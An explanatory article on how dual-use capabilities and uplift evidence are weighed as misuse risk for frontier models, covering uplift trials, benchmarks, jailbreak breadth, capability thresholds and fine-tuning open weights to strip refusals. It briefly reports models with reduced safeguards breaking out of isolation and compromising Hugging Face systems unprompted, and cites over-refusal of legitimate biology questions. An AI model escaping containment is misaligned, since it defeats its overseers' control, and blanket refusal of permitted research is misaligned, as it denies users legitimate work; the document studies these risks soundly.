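# How Dual-Use Capabilities Are Weighed as Evidence of Misuse Risk in Frontier AI Models

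## What dual-use capability is and what counts as evidence of misuse risk

A dual-use capability is a skill of an AI model that can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The standard example is finding flaws in software. Suppose a model finds that a web server's code never checks the length of incoming messages. The server's maintainer can use that finding to add the missing check, but an attacker can use it to write a message long enough to crash the machine or take control of it. In biology, a model that can explain why a laboratory procedure keeps failing is useful both to a vaccine researcher and to someone trying to grow a pathogen.

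The most advanced general-purpose models, known as frontier models, have many dual-use skills. Zhang (2026) observes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the abilities in biology, chemistry and programming that make these models valuable seem to be the ones that make them dangerous in the wrong hands. Developers and governments therefore have to judge when a skill amounts to a security concern. This question became public in June 2026, when a US order took Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 offline. Much of the disagreement comes from treating evidence that a model could help an attacker as evidence of misuse, which means that someone has actually used a model to cause or attempt harm.

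### From capability to harm

A model's skill leads to damage only if other conditions are also met. The model's safeguards (refusal training, filters, monitoring and limits on access) have to let the request through. Someone with harmful intent has to make an attempt that succeeds where it would otherwise have failed, and that success has to cause damage.

The condition about success carries most of the argument. Researchers call the improvement that a model brings to a harmful task uplift, and they measure it against a baseline: the tools, information and other models that the person already has. A rough formula joins the steps:

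added successes = would-be attackers × share who try × share who get past the safeguards × (success rate with the model − success rate at the baseline)

Suppose 1,000 people would like to carry out a certain attack, and 10% of them try. If all 100 can freely use a model without safeguards, and it raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 1 to 3, so the model adds 2. If older tools had already raised the baseline to 2.8%, the same model would add only 0.2, even though its capabilities were unchanged. With the baseline at 1%, safeguards that kept 90% of the attackers from using the model would also reduce the added successes from 2 to 0.2.

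The two reductions are the same size, but the one from the baseline is more durable. A baseline seldom falls, because nobody can recall tools already in circulation. Safeguards can fail within hours if someone publishes a way around them, and the figure then returns to 2.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked out a fuller version. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level.) They write the expected yearly harm as

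R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts in a year and D the expected damage from each success. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after an investment of t. They calculate R for a world with the safeguarded model and again for a world without any such model, and the difference is the model's uplift. Safeguards enter this calculation as lost time. If an attacker needs ten weeks with an unguarded model to reach some chance of success, and safeguards add another ten weeks of hunting for gaps, then an attacker who gives up after twelve weeks never gets there. (Those figures are invented too.)

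Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they concede that some of its assumptions are false, including that the number of attempts stays fixed. The short formula makes the same assumption, but an AI model that makes an attack look feasible may draw in people who would never have tried. If the share who try rose from 10% to 15% in the unguarded example, the added successes would rise from 2 to 3.5.

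The short formula also leaves out the size of the harm, so a defaced website and a disabled hospital each count as one success. Company policies deal with this by setting a minimum level of harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

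The formula also leaves out defensive benefits, which is probably its most serious omission for software. A model that adds two successful attacks may also help maintainers fix a thousand vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage. Zhang is more doubtful, because an attacker needs only one working exploit (code that makes use of a flaw), while defenders have to guard against every route in. The balance also differs between fields. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cites the prospect of automated cyber-defence as a reason not to demand the costliest protection for a model's parameters, but for biological and similar weapons it points to the difficulty of building defences at all. The same number of added successes can therefore justify quite different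 decisions.

### What each kind of evidence tests

Almost no single piece of evidence covers the whole chain. The table below orders the common kinds by the step they reach, from skill to real attacks. Developers' own claims come last because they are no more reliable than the tests behind them.

| Evidence | Step it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | The model has the skill, on set tasks | Whether the skill carries over to real targets |
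| Demonstrations | The model has the skill, on a realistic target | Who else could repeat the result |
| Expert red-teaming | The skill or the safeguards, depending on the set-up | How less expert attackers would fare |
| Jailbreak reports | The safeguards let a request through | Whether the answer improves on the baseline |
| Controlled uplift trials | Success with the model against success at the baseline | Whether anyone would try |
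| Recorded incidents | Someone tried, and perhaps did damage | What that person could have done without the model |
| Developers' own claims | No step directly | Everything the underlying tests leave open |

OpenAI's assessment of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 shows why a benchmark score seldom settles even the first step. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the test material during training, a problem known as contamination, so it built a new benchmark from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two zero-days, or previously unreported flaws. When experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened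 operating system, it found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

This is about the strongest evidence of skill available, because the demonstrations resolved the doubt about the perfect score. It is much weaker evidence of what ordinary users could do with the model, because OpenAI obtained the benchmark results with the access it gives defenders under a programme called Daybreak Blue, and the default version is more restricted.

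Red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker, can test those restrictions. In the procedure that Clymer and colleagues propose, specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps toward causing harm. Paid red-teamers then try to get the restricted model to fulfil them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without restrictions) and plots requests fulfilled against hours spent. The developer can then use this estimate of how long attackers would need in the risk calculation.

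A refusal rate is harder to use because it measures the share of requests that are blocked, while the formula requires the share of people who get through. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but it does not mean that 91.5% of attackers fail, because an attacker can try again. If each try were independent, someone making twenty tries would have roughly an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. Real tries are not independent, and classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers) and account bans add to the protection from the model's own refusals.

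A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and how strongly a reported jailbreak indicates misuse risk depends on its breadth. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal one unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak strictly, as a simple procedure that turns any question into one the model answers as if it had no safeguards. A universal jailbreak that becomes public can push one term in the formula, the share who get past the safeguards, towards 100%. A narrow jailbreak matters if the behaviour it unblocks was the attacker's bottleneck, but may matter very little otherwise. Proposed severity scores for jailbreaks are meant to put these differences on a common scale.

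Breadth also affects how long a developer has to respond. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak and found that, with their example settings, three months passed before the risk exceeded the acceptable level. A developer who needed one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access would have acted in time. The delay arises because the simulated attackers are novices who need weeks or months of help. They say the argument is difficult to sustain for harms that take only a few requests, which may well include some cyberattacks.

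Controlled uplift trials come closest to measuring the bracketed term in the formula. Researchers give one group the model and another group only the baseline tools, set both the same task and compare the results. The results depend heavily on who takes part. A trial with undergraduates working for a week may be weak evidence of what a funded group could do in a year. Zhang argues that evaluators routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated, and proposes that they specify six attributes beforehand: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time.

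Recorded incidents show that someone intended harm and actually tried to cause it, which laboratory tests cannot show. They rarely come with a comparison group, so anyone using them as evidence has to argue for a baseline afterwards. Few or no recorded incidents may mean that few people tried or that detection was poor. Google nonetheless counts past incidents among the factors in a release decision, and allows for weaker safeguards where the data suggest that attempts are unlikely. Some security incidents involve no misuse. During internal tests at OpenAI in 2026, models running with reduced safeguards broke out of their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reports that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The incident is evidence about the models' skill and the developer's control over them, but not about how many people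 want to attack.

Developers' claims about their models deserve more weight when they run against the developers' commercial interests. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it then delayed parts of the model's development and release. An admission followed by such delays is more persuasive than a company's assurance that its safeguards are good enough to sell the product, though a reputation for building formidable models also has commercial value.

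### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Few developers could estimate every term of the formula before each release, so most use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which the company requires stronger protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists such thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies. A company can also set a limit on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or on risk itself, which is the right quantity but very hard to estimate. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, capability thresholds became the most common type for cyber risk because they indicate danger better than computing power does and are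 easier to estimate than risk.

The evidence needed to show that a model has reached a risk threshold depends on how the threshold is worded. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" level under OpenAI's framework if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A benchmark score alone cannot establish that uplift. For cybersecurity, a model reaches the higher "Critical" level if it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human intervention. It also reaches "Critical" if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Neither cybersecurity condition refers to an attacker or a baseline, so OpenAI could decide whether Astra met the threshold by demonstration.

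Google defines its cyber threshold by consequences. A model reaches it if it gives "sufficient uplift" in high-impact attacks to raise the expected harm, and that harm is severe in scale. The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

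The meaning of these sentences depends heavily on the words "sufficient", "meaningful" and "significantly". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must still judge what such words require, which makes it hard to compare different companies' findings. It also notes that the cyber thresholds mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally do not cover expert, well-resourced groups, which may be the most capable of great harm.

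Baselines also vary, even within one policy. Google measures its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI. But when deciding whether to release a model that has crossed one, it also considers what other public models can do, reasoning that a release adds little risk if equally capable and less protected models are already available. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but every developer can use it, so each release looks harmless compared with the last while the total risk rises. Anthropic raises a related concern: if one developer pauses alone, those with the weakest protections may set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains how the company responded in the February 2026 version of its policy. Anthropic still commits to maintaining at least its existing protections, including classifiers, at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors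 do. It now treats the demand for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely as a recommendation to the whole industry, and does not promise to follow it alone.

How evidence of misuse risk is weighed also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer in that position can wait for proof that the model has crossed the threshold, or it can treat the threshold as crossed and add protections that may turn out to be unnecessary.

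A model that crosses a risk threshold can still be released. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development of a "Critical" model until it had specified matching safeguards. On 1 September 2026, it confirmed that Astra met the cyber threshold and judged the new safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later, at first reserving the most advanced security functions for a small group of testers (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). In mid-August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that the company was revising these rules, and put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

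## Claude Opus 4 and the laboratory trials: judging help with biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model released under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the relevant threshold if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, though it had not found that it did. Its policy at the time required the higher standard for any model that reached a threshold or that Anthropic had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below it.

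Anthropic had expected this situation. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had stayed well under the threshold but had improved on some weapons-related tests, so the company decided in advance to protect the next model more heavily. It wanted to have the protections working before they were required and to start finding their faults. It also said that it might remove them if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

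Most of the new safeguards targeted long conversations, because the experts Anthropic consulted thought that a model would add to the risk mainly by repeatedly advising someone through a slow, failure-prone process, and much less by supplying a single fact. Classifiers blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons in real time. Slower monitoring was meant to catch what they missed, and a reward scheme paid outsiders who reported universal jailbreaks. Vetted customers could get exemptions for legitimate research. More than 100 further controls protected the model's parameters from theft. Anthropic conceded that the classifiers would sometimes block harmless work.

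### The planning trial

Anthropic distinguishes tests that rule a model out from tests that rule it in. A rule-out test sets a fairly low bar, so if a model fails, the company can confidently conclude that it lacks the worrying ability. A model shows that it has the ability by passing a rule-in test, which sets a high bar. Rule-in tests usually need trials with people and are much harder to run, so Anthropic prioritized rule-out tests.

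The most direct evidence on Opus 4 came from a trial with human participants. Anthropic hired outside participants in groups of 8 to 10 and gave them up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, an uplift of 2.53 times. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, scored 42% ± 11%, an uplift of 1.70 times.

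Anthropic's threat analysis had put the acceptable limit at 2.8 times and the point of significant additional risk at 5 times. Opus 4 was under the limit, but close enough to it that the company applied the stricter protections. The size of the groups supports that caution. If the ± figures are 95% confidence intervals (ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data), a rough calculation puts the true ratio between 1.4 and 4.4. If they describe the spread among individual participants, the range is about 1.7 to 3.6. Both ranges include 2.8 but not 5, so the trial could not establish that the model was under the limit, nor did it show that the model had reached the point of significant additional risk.

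Every participant made at least one critical error, with or without Claude, which also suggested lower risk. The other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of two long virology exercises, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set for ruling a model in, and 0.72 on the other, which called for more testing. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and far below the 27 that would have caused concern. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the model for three days and found that it substantially increased risk at certain steps but also made mistakes that would have defeated many real attackers.

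Anthropic learned almost nothing from a written virology test because the previous model had already exceeded the experts' score. Epoch AI, a research group, found that most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk had also quickly stopped distinguishing between models.

The planning trial was small, but it put Anthropic ahead of its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind.

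### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar choice the same month, with less direct evidence. ChatGPT agent could browse the web and carry out multi-step tasks for its user. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It argued that earlier models were already on the cusp of the threshold, and that a series of seemingly minor gains can push a model over it.

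Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that lacked safeguards. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields the most, because these people already have laboratory experience and judgement. The agent still got details wrong, and the experts thought those errors could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. These were informed opinions about uplift, since nobody compared people who had the agent with people who did not.

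Boaz Barak of OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice. In August, OpenAI classified GPT-5 the same way for the same reason.

### From written answers to laboratory work

Both companies relied largely on evidence of what models could write. Laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. METR (2026) recounts that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. That result did not show whether a novice could use such answers to get results in the laboratory.

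Novices gain a lot from AI models when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered about 5% of questions correctly with the internet alone and over 17% with AI models. The share of correct answers was therefore about 3.4 times as high with the models, and the paper estimates that the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The exception was long written virology questions, on which the two groups did about equally well.

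The first laboratory studies were too small to settle much. In 2024 Anthropic ran a trial with eight people and fairly basic procedures. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the trial found no sign of uplift, but also that everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. That left little room to measure any improvement. Anthropic took the result as a hint that tacit knowledge might be a weaker barrier than many had suggested.

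*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no experience of laboratory biology. They attempted a common three-day procedure to make bacteria produce a protein. Five people had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished. A final chemical test confirmed the protein in three of the ChatGPT group's samples and two of the control group's.

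They gave no confidence interval. On the first-attempt figures, a standard approximation puts the ratio of success rates between about 0.5 and 20, which is compatible with ChatGPT lowering success, making no difference or raising it enormously. If ChatGPT had made no difference, chance would have produced a split at least this favourable to it roughly one time in four. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the control group's success.

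Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy, because a useful task is one that very few people can complete without AI. They also argued that such studies should record how people go wrong and worry less about statistical significance. Recording errors can show where a model's help fails, which a pass rate does not. In their preparatory sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and voice input kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none.

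### The Active Site trial

The largest laboratory trial came from the research organisation Active Site. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modelled the process of producing a virus. They received safety training but no instruction in the methods.

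The AI group could use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial is unusually relevant to the ASL-3 decision because it gave novices in a laboratory access to the model that Anthropic could not clear. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) achieved. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

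The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended almost every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference was significant, although it was one of many comparisons. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

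In a post hoc analysis, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value under their model, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. They also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed the step. A modest benefit is the most plausible reading, but the analyses supporting it are more exploratory than the main result.

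Between the second week and the eighth, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it came to think it helped less. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and that demonstration may teach manual skills better than text does. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans added a simpler explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, that the models often gave bad advice. Their team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task. Its first step was choosing materials, which people could do entirely on a computer.

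The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and a workable method, and 12 of those succeeded. That is a success rate of 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the earlier count. The people who chose correctly may also have been more capable, so the higher figure probably overstates the ability of the group as a whole. It still weakens the conclusion that poor manual skill was the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and coped better with poorly worded questions, so a repeat of the trial might come out differently.

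Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at SecureBio, also dispute how much protection inexperience gives. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, they argue that a person can learn manual techniques in days or weeks but needs years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures, and that the simplest routes to misuse require mainly basic skills. The Active Site results partly support this argument. More than half of the novices learned to grow cells using only the internet, a task the organisers had expected to be hard. Yet about 94% of participants failed to complete the core sequence in eight weeks, even in a fully equipped laboratory.

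### What the trials can and cannot establish

A null result from a trial of this size is weak evidence of safety. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people in either group succeeded that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The participants also differed from the people who matter most for security. They were students who worked alone in four-hour sessions and were not allowed to study the subject between sessions. A determined group could take longer, divide the work and recruit someone with training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may depend on what the user already knows, and that experts in adjacent disciplines may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. This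 matches what OpenAI's experts expected. If that is right, a trial of complete novices may measure uplift in the group with the least to gain. The software built around a model, which lets it plan and use other tools, can also make it more capable.

Other features of the trial, however, made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. It also simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concedes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

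High test scores, by contrast, can overstate how much a model would help a novice. Test questions are usually complete and expertly worded, and they reward answers that a specialist would recognise as correct. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately, and then tell good advice from bad. Novices using models that had outscored virologists on written tests completed the laboratory work at about the same rate as novices using the internet. A high score is therefore a good reason to run a trial with people, but a poor substitute for the trial's result.

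Part of the disagreement comes from the word "uplift", which has referred to a ratio of planning grades (2.53), a ratio of odds on computer tasks (4.16) and a ratio of completion rates in a laboratory (0.79). These figures are not directly comparable. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends naming the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison every time. For the Active Site trial, that would be the effect of mid-2025 models on novices' completion of laboratory tasks, compared with the internet alone.

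Even a precise ratio would not measure risk directly, because it doesn't account for how many people try. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They associated that finding with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These are opinions about a hypothetical result, but they suggest that informed people expect a large gain in laboratory skill to produce a much smaller increase in harm.

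### Acting before proof

The argument for precaution starts from the unequal harm of the two possible mistakes. Protecting Opus 4 unnecessarily would deny some biologists answers and increase Anthropic's spending on computing, but if the company failed to protect a model that did help someone start an epidemic, nobody could undo the damage. Anthropic describes the danger as low probability and high impact, and says its own staff disagree about its size.

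Trials also take time. Active Site began its trial in late June 2025, a month after the release of Opus 4, and published the results in February 2026. A company that waited for this evidence would have offered the model for nine months without the stronger protections, only to get an inconclusive answer about a model that was no longer new. In its account of the trial, GovAI argues that rigorous long-term studies do not fit commercial release schedules and recommends running them separately, ideally every six months. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for making its classification without definitive evidence, as an example for other developers.

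The burden of precaution, however, falls mainly on people doing legitimate work. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested several models on legitimate biology questions. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none. The questions came from a test designed to expose excessive refusal, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. After the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the system diverted a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions to a weaker model.

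If existing tests can show danger but not safety, as Krueger argued, a company that acts whenever it "cannot rule out" danger may never find grounds to stop. Anthropic said only that it might lift the protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold, which means little if no feasible experiment could show that. Sceptics can also point out that the largest laboratory trial found no significant effect on its main measure. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives rise to biological weapons"), published in September 2026, reports that quite a few scientists consider existing measures sufficient. It also reports that Anthropic admitted some users had asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens. These requests are evidence about attempts, which no uplift trial can provide, though asking a model for instructions is still far from making a weapon.

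For Opus 4, the case for precaution seems stronger than the case against it, because the trial result was close to the limit, the protections were narrow, and Anthropic could loosen them later. The same reasoning would not automatically justify a much more restrictive step, such as withholding a model from everyone, on equally uncertain evidence.

By 2026 the uncertainty was about a higher level of ability. Anthropic now used two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with a basic technical background make known weapons, and CB-2 covers substituting for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced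 attackers. In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities and again placed the model below CB-2, with some uncertainty.

In its own assessment, the company had thus found what it had only assumed as a precaution in 2025. The laboratory trials provide little direct support for this finding, because they tested models from 2025 or earlier. The evidence is weaker still for CB-2, because a trial would have to measure how much a model adds to the work of specialists. GovAI expects such trials to be substantially harder to design and run, and urges researchers to begin piloting them now.

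### Rules for deciding when a model has crossed a threshold

Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 depended on whether it judged 2.53 to be close enough to 2.8. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of whom work or worked at Amazon, propose settling more of the decision beforehand. Their framework, set out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, requires evaluators to specify who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack the plans must cover, and how large an improvement counts as material.

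The trial tested a pre-release model with 527 participants, most of whom had taken some relevant coursework but held no degree in the field. One group wrote attack plans with only public tools. A second group had the model from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. This design separates help in creating a plan from help in improving one. Experts then scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing which ones had involved the model.

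Under the main rule, uplift is material if the model improves a score by at least 10% of its range and the improvement is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Both conditions must hold for new plans and for revised ones. Further criteria cover the quality and reliability of the model's instructions.

The results show that expert-sounding answers are weak evidence of material uplift. Experts rated 69% of the model-assisted plans in the chemical domain, 68% in the radiological domain and 19% in biology as containing instruction of expert level or better, but Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only in the radiological domain. They report that the developer then added training and filters to address the radiological problem, and that the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds. No one carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses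 about feasibility.

Fixing the criteria in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away an unwelcome result. But this rule requires evidence that a model is dangerous, whereas the ASL-3 policy required evidence that it was safe, so a study too small to detect anything would find no material uplift in any model. The choice of rule also changes how the Opus 4 planning trial is judged. Its gain of 38 percentage points easily exceeds 10% of the range, but was below Anthropic's limit when expressed as a ratio.

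To clear a model, an evaluator would instead need to show that the upper end of the confidence interval lies below the level of concern. Active Site's main result would narrowly meet that standard at Anthropic's limit of 2.8, since its interval ended at 2.62. That result would apply only to novices using mid-2025 models, and it assumes that a limit meant for overall risk also applies to completing three laboratory tasks.

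### Measuring with the safeguards on

Anthropic's planning trial, OpenAI's expert sessions and the Active Site trial all used models with some or all safeguards removed. This is the right way to find out what a model is capable of. It is also the right way to test a model that anyone can download, because users can remove its safeguards. For a model available only through the company's own service, this method overstates the help most attackers would get.

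Mahato's study addresses this second question by recording where each block happens between the request and the delivered answer. The AI provider may refuse a request, or a later filter may stop or edit the answer. If the provider refuses a third of legitimate questions, the filter cannot lower that share, because those requests never reach it. Mahato therefore limits how many legitimate requests the provider and filter together may affect, and treats a system as unsuitable if the provider alone exceeds that limit.

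Two of the six tested combinations of model and filters met a 20% limit on interference with ordinary research questions. Both used the same Claude Opus model, and almost all of their ability to distinguish risky requests from harmless ones came from the model's own refusals. The added filters contributed nothing to this ability in one case and slightly reduced it in the other. On 104 new pairs of harmless and adversarial questions, both systems still blocked the adversarial ones more often, but their interference with harmless questions could have been as high as 52% and 41%, so both failed the limit.

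Researchers also learn little from a block about how much useful information the unblocked answers contain. Mahato tested whether other AI models could judge this automatically, and none met the standard set in advance. "Uplift" in this study means a change in test results under different safeguards, and Mahato makes no claim about human ability or reduced biological risk. A trial comparing three groups of people, using the internet, a safeguarded model or an unrestricted model, would measure both the danger and the share of it that the safeguards remove.

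## OpenAI's gpt-oss: judging a model whose safeguards can be removed

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters (the "weights"), run it and alter it. When Anthropic finds a weakness in the safeguards around Claude Opus 4, it can tighten the classifiers or close accounts. OpenAI gave up those options for gpt-oss when it published the weights.

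Users can train a downloaded model to stop refusing, and they can run it without the filters and monitoring that a company applies to its own service. If the model proves more dangerous than expected, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot recall the copies people already have. In the formula for added successes, the share of attackers who get past the safeguards therefore rises towards 100% and stays there. The estimate of harm then depends on the model's capability, the baseline and the number of people who try.

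Most attackers would not have to remove the safeguards themselves, because one skilled team can do it and republish the model for ordinary users to download (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). The largest models still need costly hardware and expertise to run, which keeps some people out. Even so, Tse and colleagues conclude that a capability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a closed one.

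### Tuning the model towards harm

Refusal rates are weak evidence about a model whose safeguards can be removed, so OpenAI tried to find out what a capable attacker could turn gpt-oss into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They took on that attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training methods, and produced one version that almost never refused and others trained to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

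OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the tests had to determine whether an attacker could raise the model to the "High" level of OpenAI's framework in either field, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models generally.

For the first question, Wallace and colleagues compared the tuned gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, because OpenAI had already placed o3 below High. In biology, the tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and lower on the other internal tests. On outside tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after extra training on that skill.

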